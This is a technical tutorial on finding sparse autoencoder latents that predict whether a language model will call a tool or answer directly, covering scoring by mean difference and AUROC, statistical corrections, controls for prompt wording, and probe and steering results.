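# Finding sparse autoencoder latents that track a model's choice between two actions, and controlling for prompt wording

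## Sparse autoencoder latents and a model's choice between two actions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Researchers hope that each non-zero latent stands for something a person could name. They can use SAEs to look for signs of a choice the model is about to make, such as whether to call an external tool or answer a question directly. They usually do this by comparing runs that ended in one action with runs that ended in the other and finding the latents that differ most between the two groups.

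The two groups of requests nearly always differ in more than the action. For example, requests that lead a model to use a calculator tend to contain long sums and words like "compute". A latent that separates the groups may be responding to the sums or the words rather than to the action, and comparing the groups is not enough to tell these apart.

### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers, called an activation. Most SAEs take as input the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Qwen3-8B, an openly released model often used in research on tool calling, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

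Those 4,096 numbers are not very informative one at a time, because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and the methods meant to recover the features. One such method, the SAE, learns many more directions than there are dimensions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them.

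The standard form, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each entry $z_i$ belongs to one latent, and its value is that latent's activation on this token. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern that the latent responds to. The ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$ below, is the latent's decoder direction, a direction in the model's own activation space. Written out, the decoder is a weighted sum:

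$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by $\lambda$. If a latent reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty, training pushes it to zero on that token. The penalty and the ReLU together keep most latents at zero most of the time. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each token, setting the rest to zero.

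Only a small fraction of an SAE's latents are active on any token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of SAEs for the Qwen models, uses TopK with $k$ equal to 50 or 100. Its SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 latents, so at most one latent in several hundred is non-zero on any token. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Some latents are "dead", meaning they almost never activate. The SAE's reconstruction is also only approximate, and a search over latents cannot find anything that remains in $x - \hat{x}$, because no latent represents it.

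### Why a latent need not be a concept

The SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units, but it doesn't specify which properties of the text those units should represent. Many papers nonetheless call the units "features", which suggests that they are the variables the model itself uses. Shi and colleagues call them "latents" instead, because researchers have to establish whether the units match those variables.

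Feature splitting is one of a few well-known ways the match between latents and concepts can fail. It occurs when an SAE divides a broad concept among several narrower latents. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a large SAE may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model's behaviour depends on the general category.

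Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose feature B only occurs together with a more general feature A, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE with one latent for each incurs two units of penalty on every input that contains both. If the A latent is instead inactive on those inputs and the B latent's decoder direction represents both features, the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty falls to one unit. The A latent then seems to track A in most examples but is inactive when B is present. If A were "about to call a tool" and B "about to call the calculator", the A latent could be inactive on every calculator trial, so it would rank lower when latents are ranked by how well they separate calls from direct answers.

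The latents found also depend on the SAE's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that there is no single correct list of latents to discover, since latents in a large SAE can often be broken down into combinations of simpler ones. So "latent 6,012 is the tool-call latent" is a claim only about one SAE, at one layer of one model, and it needs its own evidence.

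### From a trial to one number per latent

Suppose a language model has access to a calculator. Its prompt contains general instructions, a description of the calculator, a template for formatting a call, and a request such as "Compute 38 × 47." The model can either write a structured call, which outside software runs, or write the answer, "1,786," directly. One run from prompt to action is a trial.

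In some models, the first token shows which action the model has chosen. Qwen3 starts every tool call with a special marker, and *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a tool call if it begins with that marker and as a direct answer if it begins with ordinary text.

A trial involves hundreds of tokens, dozens of layers and tens of thousands of latents. To compare trials, researchers reduce each one to a single number per latent, which requires three decisions.

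The first is the layer, which also determines the set of latents, because an SAE normally fits only the layer it was trained on. Templeton and colleagues used the middle of the model, where they expected abstract features. Gao and colleagues went later but stopped before the last layers, to avoid features specialised for predicting the next token. The same concern applies to tool calls, because a latent close to the output may relate more to the marker than to the choice. Some researchers read several layers to avoid depending on one. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) join the latents from six layers of one model and four of another.

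The next choice is the readout position, the token at which to record. An activation depends only on the tokens up to and including its own, so the last prompt token is the natural choice because its activation can reflect the whole prompt before the model writes anything. It is less natural for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they act. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, use the last prompt token when the model acts immediately and the end of the reasoning when it does not. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, record at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends. Later positions are closer to the action, but by then the model may have written "I should use the calculator", and a latent that merely responds to that sentence will separate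 the two groups very well.

The last decision is how to pool, if the readout covers more than one token. With $T$ as the set of chosen tokens and $z_i(t)$ as the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, the usual options are

$$a_i = z_i(t_{\text{last}}), \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} z_i(t), \qquad a_i = \max_{t \in T} z_i(t).$$

A latent's maximum, mean and last-token activations can differ greatly. If a latent has an activation of 3 on the word "compute" and 0 on the next 31 tokens, its maximum is 3, its mean is about 0.09 and its last-token value is 0. A single word anywhere in the window can determine the maximum, which is a drawback when controlling for prompt wording. The last-token value is less sensitive to wording, but earlier words can still affect it because the model copies their information forward.

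The order of averaging and encoding also matters. Tatsat and Shater average the model's activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, then apply the encoder. Suppose that, before the ReLU, the latent above had the value 3 on "compute" and −1 on each of the other tokens. The average is then −0.875, which the ReLU turns into 0. Applying the encoder and ReLU to each token before averaging would instead give 3/32, or about 0.09.

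The result is a table with one row per trial, one column per latent, and a column for the action. Scores computed from this table, such as the mean difference and AUROC, rank the latents.

### Labels come from what the model did

The extra column should record the action the model took on each trial, because models do not always do what a prompt calls for. Suppose there are 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones, and the model calls the calculator on 70 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones. If the labels came from the design of the experiment, with hard sums labelled "call" and easy ones "answer directly", 50 of the 200 would be wrong. Because these labels depend only on difficulty, the top latents would tend to be ones that track difficulty, and they might have no connection with the model's action.

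In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) separate a model's need for a tool from its choice to call one. They first give the model each question ten times without any tool, and count a tool as necessary if the model fails at least once. Then they supply the tool and record whether the model calls it. The most useful questions for isolating the model's decision are those where need and choice differ, either because the model doesn't call a necessary tool or because it calls an unnecessary one.

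Some studies label trials by what the model should do rather than what it does. Tatsat and Shater use the correct next step in a dataset of recorded tool use, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses whether a tool is necessary. These labels suit a monitor that warns of missed calls, but they don't track the model's choice, since a latent could predict them perfectly in a model that never called a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues split their trials by what the model actually did, even though their main benchmark comes with correct actions marked.

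If the model picks its tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can lead to a call on one run and a direct answer on the next. No latent at the last prompt token can distinguish the two runs, because the model computes the activation there before any random draw, so it is the same in both. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model always take its most probable token, which gives each prompt a single action.

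### Four things a high-scoring latent might follow

If the labels are right and some latent is far more active on trials that ended in a call, there are at least four possible explanations.

A latent that distinguishes the two actions may be a wording latent, which responds to particular words, phrases or formats regardless of what the model then does. Gong and colleagues build pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, such as "write" against "discuss", and keep the pairs in which the model calls a tool for one prompt and not the other. In these pairs the verb and the action always change together, so a latent for the verb would get a perfect score. In the calculator example, a latent for "compute" should stay active when the model directly answers a request containing that word, and should be inactive when the model calls the calculator in response to "How much is 38 × 47?"

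A latent may instead track a fact about the situation, such as that the sum is hard or that a suitable tool is available. Rewording the request should not affect such a latent, and it should stay active on hard sums that the model answers without using a tool.

Researchers usually hope that the latent is a decision latent, meaning that it tracks the choice itself. With the wording and the situation held fixed or varied independently of the action, a decision latent should be active when the model is going to call the calculator and inactive when it is not. It should be active even when the model needlessly uses the calculator for an easy sum.

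The fourth possibility is that the latent tracks the word the model is about to write. In Qwen3 this is very hard to distinguish from the choice, because choosing to call the tool and writing the marker first are by definition the same event. The two can be distinguished when the model writes a sentence of explanation before calling the tool. At the end of that prompt, a next-word latent should be inactive, while a decision latent should already be active if the model has settled on the call by then. They can also be distinguished when the prompt asks the model to reproduce the marker as text, with no tool involved. In that case the next-word latent should be active and the decision latent should not.

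Four trials are enough to distinguish the interpretations, since each one predicts a different pattern of results. All four trials measure latent activations at the last prompt token, and the fourth relies on the assumption that the model has already made its choice by that token.

| What the latent follows | "Compute", hard sum, direct answer | Other wording, hard sum, immediate call | Other wording, easy sum, immediate call | Other wording, easy sum, a sentence and then a call |
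|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "compute" | active | silent | silent | silent |
| The difficulty of the sum | active | active | silent | silent |
| The choice to call | silent | active | active | active |
| The marker as next token | silent | active | active | silent |

Real latents will be less clear-cut than this, and one latent can respond to more than one of these things. The four also tend to be correlated in ordinary data, because the words describe a situation, the situation affects the choice, and the choice determines the next word. Telling them apart takes trials that break at least one of these links, which wording controls are meant to provide.

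### Probes, steering and ablation

Work in this area often uses linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a model's raw activations or from an SAE's latents. It computes $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $x$ is the input and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the input contains information about the label, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

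Steering replaces the model's activation $x$ with $x + \alpha d$ as it runs. The direction $d$ may be a latent's decoder direction or, as in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, the average activation on tool trials minus the average on the other trials. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the tool call, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away.

Ablation removes a latent's contribution by setting $z_i$ to zero or to a reference average. Setting it to zero subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation, so it has no effect on trials where the latent was already inactive. Tatsat and Shater set latents to zero and then rerun their probe, which, as they point out, tests what the probe relies on. Testing what the model relies on requires putting the edited activation back into the model before it writes its next token.

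## Scoring latents by mean difference and AUROC

The mean difference and AUROC each turn a latent's column in the table of trials into a single score. The latent that ranks best on one can rank far lower on the other, mainly because most latents are inactive on most trials.

### The formulas

Let $C$ be the set of trials that ended in a tool call and $D$ the set that ended in a direct answer, with $n_C$ and $n_D$ trials in them. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on trial $j$, the latent's mean difference is

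$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{j \in C} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n_D}\sum_{k \in D} a_{ik}$$

A positive value means the latent is more active, on average, before calls than before direct answers. The value has the same units as the activations, whose scale varies a lot between models and layers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the activation vector at one layer of several models and found about 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B and 35 for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen model, the magnitude of the top-ranked latent rose from 2.0 at layer 12 to 29.1 at layer 24. A mean difference of 6 may therefore be large for one model or layer and small for another, and a ranking that mixes layers will tend to favour the late ones.

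Cohen's $d$ gets rid of the units by dividing the mean difference by the latent's typical spread within each group:

$$d_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_C - 1)\,s_{C}^2 + (n_D - 1)\,s_{D}^2}{n_C + n_D - 2}}$$

Here $s_C$ and $s_D$ are the latent's standard deviations over the call trials and the direct-answer trials. A $d$ of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

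AUROC works on pairs of trials instead of averages. Every call trial forms a pair with every direct-answer trial. A pair counts 1 if the call trial has the higher activation, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = \frac{1}{n_C\, n_D}\sum_{j \in C}\sum_{k \in D}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > a_{ik}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a_{ik}]\Big)$$

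A latent unrelated to the action has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A latent that is higher on every call trial than on any direct-answer trial scores 1, and the reverse pattern scores 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling all of them doesn't change it.

The double sum, before the division, is the $U$ statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test of whether one group tends to have larger values than another. There is a quicker way to get it. Sort all the trials by activation, give tied trials their average rank, and add up the ranks of the call trials to get $R_i$. Then

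$$U_i = R_i - \frac{n_C(n_C+1)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_i = \frac{U_i}{n_C\, n_D}$$

This makes it practical to score tens of thousands of latents and also means a p-value for $U$ is a p-value for AUROC.

### Two latents, ten trials per action

Suppose there are ten trials of each action. Latent A has an activation of 20 on three call trials and 0 on the other seventeen trials. Latent B has activations near 2 on call trials and near 1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group and no overlap between the groups.

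| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Call trials | 20 on three, 0 on seven | near 2 on all ten |
| Direct answers | 0 on all ten | near 1 on all ten |
| Mean difference | 6 | 1 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.88 | 5 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Latent A averages 60/10 = 6 on call trials and 0 on direct answers, so its mean difference is 6. To compute its AUROC, we compare each of the ten call trials with each of the ten direct answers, which makes 100 pairs. The latent is active on three call trials, and its activation on each is higher than on all ten direct answers, which gives 30 points. The other seven call trials tie with all ten direct answers, and those 70 ties are worth half a point each, or 35 points. The total is 65 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.65.

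Latent A's mean difference is six times latent B's, although latent A is inactive before seven of the ten calls. Doubling its three activations from 20 to 40 would double its mean difference to 12 but leave its $d$ and AUROC unchanged. The evidence for latent A is also weak. If a latent is active on three of these twenty trials at random, there is about a 10% chance that all three are call trials. An SAE with thousands of rarely active latents will have many that look like latent A by chance, and those with the largest activations will rank highest by mean difference.

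AUROC ignores the size of the difference between call trials and direct answers. A latent with an activation of 1.01 on every call trial and 1.00 on every direct answer scores a perfect 1.0, even though a difference that small could come from something like prompt length. Both AUROC and the mean difference are worth checking.

Cohen's $d$ suits normally distributed data. If the activations in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC would equal $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Latent A's $d$ of 0.88 would then correspond to an AUROC of 0.73, but its actual AUROC is 0.65 because its activations are mostly zeros with a few twenties. Cohen's $d$ is also undefined for a latent that is inactive on every trial, since both the mean difference and the spread are zero.

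### The ceiling on a sparse latent's AUROC

The calculation for latent A generalises. Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of the call trials and never on direct answers, and draw one trial of each kind at random. With probability $p$ the call trial is active and has the higher activation. With probability $1 - p$ both trials are silent, and the tie counts ½. So

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p) = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

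A latent that is active only on call trials must be active on 80% of them to reach an AUROC of 0.9. If an SAE has split a concept across several latents, each one can therefore score low. For example, four latents might track calls to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a weather service, with each tool accounting for a quarter of the calls. None of the four could score above 0.625, even though together they identify every call.

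Precision and recall show this more clearly than AUROC alone. Precision is the share of a latent's active trials that are calls, and recall is the share of calls on which the latent is active. Latent A has a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, take high precision with low recall as a sign that a unit may represent something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit either represents something broader or responds to several unrelated things.

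If the latent is also active on a share $q$ of the direct answers, there is one more case to count. Let $w$ be the probability that the call trial has the higher activation when both trials are active, with ties again counted as half. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-q) + pqw$$

A high AUROC does not show that a latent is specific to calls. A latent that is active on every call ($p = 1$) has an AUROC of $1 - q + qw$. It could be active on 55% of direct answers ($q = 0.55$) and still score 0.96 if the call trial has the higher activation in 93% of the pairs where both are active ($w = 0.93$).

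### High AUROC in latents that are active on the wrong texts

This happens in practice. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can find the SAE latent for a given concept. Ten agents each worked on 20 tasks. In each task, the agent received a concept, such as "Portuguese text" or "tax filing", wrote its own test sentences, looked at which latents were active on them, and submitted one of the 131,072 latents in an SAE for the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The benchmark then computed that latent's AUROC on eight texts that express the concept and twelve that do not. Eight of the twelve were "hard negatives", chosen to be easy to confuse with the concept, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar.

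The latents chosen by one agent, Kimi K3, were active on 99% of the positive texts and 55% of the hard negatives, but their AUROC against the hard negatives was 96.3%. The reference latents, picked by human experts, were active on 61% of the hard negatives and had an AUROC of 99.2%. Both AUROCs were high because AUROC depends only on how the activations rank, and activations were usually lower on hard negatives than on positive texts.

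The reference latent for Portuguese scored between 14.4 and 25.4 on the eight Portuguese sentences. It was also active on six of the eight hard negatives, with a highest value of 13.0 on an English sentence that explains the words "uma" and "não". Every Portuguese sentence still scored higher than every control text, so the AUROC was exactly 1. But when another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the same latent on a new English passage about the Portuguese language, the activation was 33.7, higher than on any of the Portuguese sentences. Adding that passage to the controls would have lowered the AUROC below 1. Because AUROC always depends on the choice of negative examples, the direct answers used as negatives for tool calls should include requests that closely resemble those that lead to calls.

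The score also depends on how token activations are pooled. Tan and colleagues average each text's three largest activations. Using only the largest lowers the AUROC of the latent that GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese from 1.000 to 0.969, equivalent to ranking three of the 96 pairs wrongly. The cause was a list of Portuguese words inside an English sentence, where the latent reached 5.56 on one token and did not activate on any other. AUROC figures from different studies cannot be compared reliably unless the pooling is the same.

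The latents the agents chose came fairly close to the reference latents on AUROC but did much worse when the benchmark used them to steer the model, so ranking latents by their effect on the output could produce quite a different list.

### How a filter for neurons became a ranking of latents

Given how it scores latent A, the mean difference makes more sense as a quick filter than as a way to rank latents. Gurnee and colleagues used it as a filter on single neurons, not SAE latents, in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 properties of text, they wanted the best classifier that used at most $k$ neurons. There are too many possible sets of $k$ neurons to test them all, so a common shortcut is to score the neurons one at a time and keep the best.

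They list several scores from earlier work, including the absolute difference between a neuron's class means, the mutual information between the neuron and the label, and the size of the neuron's coefficient in a classifier trained on all the neurons with a penalty that favours small coefficients. Their own two methods first keep only the neurons with the largest mean differences, to save computing time. One method then retrains the classifier several times, dropping the neurons with the smallest coefficients at each step. The other finds the provably best small set. They then test the result on text they did not use for selection.

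Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, applied the same ranking to SAE latents and credited it to Gurnee and colleagues. They wanted to detect things like harassment and violence from the activations of a version of GPT-4o. They took each latent's maximum over the tokens of a passage, averaged it within each class, and took the absolute difference between the two averages. About 1,000 of the SAE's 512,000 latents worked well as input to a linear probe.

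In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same ranking by absolute difference to steering. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, they keep between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072 latents, set the others to zero, and rebuild the activations before computing a steering direction.

All of these methods can tolerate many ranking mistakes. If 300 of the 1,000 latents on a shortlist are useless, the probe can give them small weights. A researcher who picks the top latent and calls it "the tool-call latent" needs much better evidence that it belongs at the top. Taking the absolute value is also unhelpful for labeling a single latent, because it hides whether the latent is more active before tool calls or before direct answers.

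### The best of many latents by luck

Even if no latent had anything to do with the action, some latent would have the highest score, and that score could look impressive. For a latent with no ties and no relation to the action, the standard deviation of AUROC is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_C + n_D + 1}{12\, n_C\, n_D}}$$

With 50 trials per action, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{101/30{,}000}$, or about 0.058, so a single latent would rarely exceed an AUROC of 0.62 by chance. But the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,384 independent, tie-free latents would reach about $0.5 + 4 \times 0.058 \approx 0.73$ by chance. With 200 trials per action it would reach about 0.61, and with 500 about 0.57.

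The problem is much worse in small experiments. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of twenty trials are the calls, and a latent with no tied values scores a perfect 1.0 under exactly one of them. If the latents are independent and have no ties, an SAE with about 64,000 latents, like those for Qwen3-8B, has about a 30% chance of containing at least one that perfectly separates ten calls from ten direct answers by luck. Latent B's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence if somebody found latent B by searching.

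Real latents are correlated and their activations include ties, so these figures are only a rough guide. Ties reduce the spread of chance scores. With 50 trials per action, a latent active on ten of the 100 trials has a standard deviation of about 0.030 and cannot score above 0.6. Correlation between latents also lowers the highest score expected by chance, because there are fewer independent chances of a high score. But if the 50 trials for each action are ten versions of each of five requests, they carry less information than 50 unrelated trials, and chance scores spread more widely than the formula predicts. If each of the 16,384 latents were active on ten of the 100 trials at random, about ten latents would be active only on calls. If somebody picked out a latent because it is never active before a direct answer, that pattern is therefore weak evidence that the latent tracks the choice.

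### Corrected p-values

Testing 16,384 latents unrelated to the choice at the usual 0.05 level would give about 800 false positives. The simplest remedy is to require smaller p-values. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here. With 50 trials per action and no ties, a latent would need an AUROC of about 0.76 to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows some false positives and limits their share among the selected latents. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ latents. *VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) applied it to an SAE for a model that designs proteins, after computing each latent's AUROC for separating hazardous proteins from harmless ones and running a Mann–Whitney test on each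 of the 12,288 latents. About 340 latents passed at one layer, which allows for roughly 17 false positives, and the best had an AUROC of 0.819.

A false positive here is a latent with no relation to the label. If the word "compute" really is more common before calls, a latent that tracks the word is related to the label, so no correction for multiple tests will remove it.

### Shuffling the labels

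A permutation test estimates how high the best latent would score by chance. The researcher shuffles the action labels among the trials, recomputes every latent's score, and records only the largest, repeating this a few hundred times. Each shuffle keeps every trial's activations together, so the test accounts for ties and for correlations between latents. If $b$ of $P$ shuffles produce a maximum at least as large as a latent's real score, that latent's p-value is $(b+1)/(P+1)$, which is already corrected for searching over many latents.

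Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a test of this kind. They asked Qwen3-1.7B twenty introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and twenty practical ones, such as how to change a tyre, and collected 100 answers to each. Pool A contained the introspective answers that used at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality". Pool B contained the remaining introspective answers, and pool C the practical ones. They averaged each latent over the tokens of each answer and ranked the latents by

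$$r_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta_i^{AB} - \mu_{AB}}{\sigma_{AB}} + \frac{\Delta_i^{AC} - \mu_{AC}}{\sigma_{AC}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_i^{AB}$ and $\Delta_i^{AC}$ are the latent's mean differences between pool A and each of the other two pools. Subtracting the mean over all latents, $\mu$, and dividing by the standard deviation over all latents, $\sigma$, puts the two differences on the same scale before averaging them. This isn't the same as Cohen's $d$, because it divides every latent by the same number, so a latent with a few huge activations keeps its advantage.

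The permutation test used the plain difference between pools A and C. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, while the real one was 31.55. No shuffle came close, which rules out chance. But the two pools came from different questions and their answers covered different subjects, so a latent that tracked almost any of those differences would also have passed. The test also shuffled answers individually, as if they were independent, although each question had 100 answers. This makes the shuffled maxima too small. The error hardly matters with a gap this large, but shuffling whole questions would be safer in a closer case.

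### Resampling the ranks

A latent may clearly beat chance while its exact rank remains uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 500 bootstrap samples from a pool of answers, each the same size as the pool and drawn at random with replacement. They then recomputed the ranking for each sample. The top latent stayed in first or second place in 95% of the samples. Two other latents they studied later had rank intervals of 8 to 17 and 3 to 22, so conclusions should not depend much on which of the two ranked higher. All twelve of their leading latents stayed in the top 50 in every sample.

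The resampling should follow the structure of the data. In a later experiment, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured how often unsteered Qwen3-1.7B used a disclaimer such as "as an AI" when asked about itself. Resampling whole questions widened the interval around 87.5% from 79–93% to 77–97%. A latent's rank can also be stable because of prompt wording. A latent for "compute" will rank high in every sample if the word is in most of the requests that led to calls.

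### Rescoring on held-out trials

The top latent's score is usually too high, even when the latent is good, because the search favours latents whose scores were raised by chance on these trials. Scoring the chosen latents again on trials not used in the search removes this bias. A latent that reached an AUROC of 0.73 purely by chance will usually score near 0.5 on the new trials.

It also makes the correction much less strict. If a researcher tests ten latents on 50 new trials per action, there are only ten tests to correct for, and a tie-free latent needs an AUROC of about 0.65 instead of 0.76 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. However, this leaves fewer trials for the search.

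The new trials should not repeat the questions or, ideally, the wording of the trials used to select the latents. Tillman and Mossing had several answers to many of their questions in one dataset, so they made sure that no question appeared in both the training and the test set. Splitting by template goes further by giving the held-out prompts unfamiliar wording. This separation breaks down easily. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the agents never saw the evaluation texts, but the experts who chose the reference latents had checked their candidates on those same texts, which may account for some of the reference latents' lead over the agents.

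### Scores that ignore direction

A latent that is active before direct answers and inactive before calls has an AUROC below 0.5, and may be just as interesting as one with the opposite pattern. To catch both, some researchers report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This score cannot fall below 0.5, so its average for a useless latent is above 0.5. With no ties, the average is about 0.55 for 50 trials per action and about 0.6 for ten, so a table of latents with scores around 0.55 may show only chance variation. The maximum over 16,384 useless latents changes less, rising only from about 0.73 to 0.74 with 50 trials per action, because looking in both directions is like doubling the number of latents.

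Comparing such a score with shuffled scores that take the larger value in the same way solves the problem, as does deciding before the final test which class higher values indicate. Tillman and Mossing did the latter for one of their methods, which finds a direction in the activations without identifying which end stands for which class. They chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC on the training set, so a useless direction averages 0.5 on the test set.

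### The procedure

1. Choose the layer, readout position and pooling method before looking at any scores. Run the trials and label each one with the action the model took.
2. Set aside some of the trials, up to half, for the final test. Keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split.
3. Drop latents that are active on very few of the search trials. Set this limit without looking at the labels.
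4. For each remaining latent, compute the mean difference with its sign, the AUROC with ties counted as half, and the share of trials of each action on which the latent is active.
5. Rank the latents by AUROC. Look separately at latents with a large mean difference and a modest AUROC, since each may cover only one kind of call.
6. Shuffle the labels at least several hundred times, moving related trials together. Record the highest score from each shuffle, and keep the latents whose real scores exceed 95% of these maxima.
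7. Resample the search trials with replacement, again keeping related trials together, and record how much each latent's rank varies.
8. Write down a short list of latents and the direction of each one. Rescore them on the held-out trials, and correct the p-values for the length of the list.
9. Report the held-out scores with the number of trials, the number of latents searched, and how often each latent was active before the other action.

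## The case that a high-scoring latent tracks the decision

A latent that passes the statistical checks is related to the model's action in some way, and it could represent the decision itself. If the model decides whether to make a call before it writes anything, its activations at the last prompt token must differ between calls and direct answers. If most of that difference lies along one direction, a linear score can detect it. Training an SAE on those activations then favors learning a separate latent for that direction.

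The reason comes from the SAE's loss. Suppose the choice to call adds a vector of length $s$ to the activation, in a direction that no other active latent covers. A latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and lies along that vector contributes

$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

to the loss when its activation is $z$. The minimum is at $z = s - \lambda/2$, so switching the latent on lowers the loss whenever $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. This only works if the SAE's training text contains enough choices of this kind. An SAE trained mostly on ordinary web pages may see too few tool calls to learn the latent.

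### The action is readable before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested the timing on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, NVIDIA's When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice test examples, each with a request and a list of tools that is sometimes empty. The right response is a tool call in about 57% of them. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help. They also used examples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In both sets, they labeled each of the model's responses as tool or no tool.

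They trained a separate linear probe for each sampled layer and position. Just before the first reasoning token, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. AUROC dropped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining trials, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

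The study used dense probes, which take every number in the activation as input, and did not involve an SAE. It shows that the activations contain information about the coming action that an SAE could find. A single latent may not hold that information, since a dense probe can reach 0.95 by adding up many weak signals.

The same study then steered the models. They used the difference between the average activations on tool and no-tool trials, recorded before any reasoning. For each model, benchmark and direction of steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues used 100 examples that they had kept out of the probe training and the averages. They summarise the share of actions that flipped as 7% to 79%. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the rates ran from 11% to 79%:

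| Model and benchmark | Call became no call | No call became call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction for true versus false answers, taken from a set of logic questions, on activations of similar size. This flipped 0% of the actions for every model and benchmark. A large push in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to flip an action, and it is unlikely that many of the flips were ordinary variation between runs. But this control is easy to beat. A harder one would use a direction taken from the same tool prompts that separates, say, long requests from short ones.

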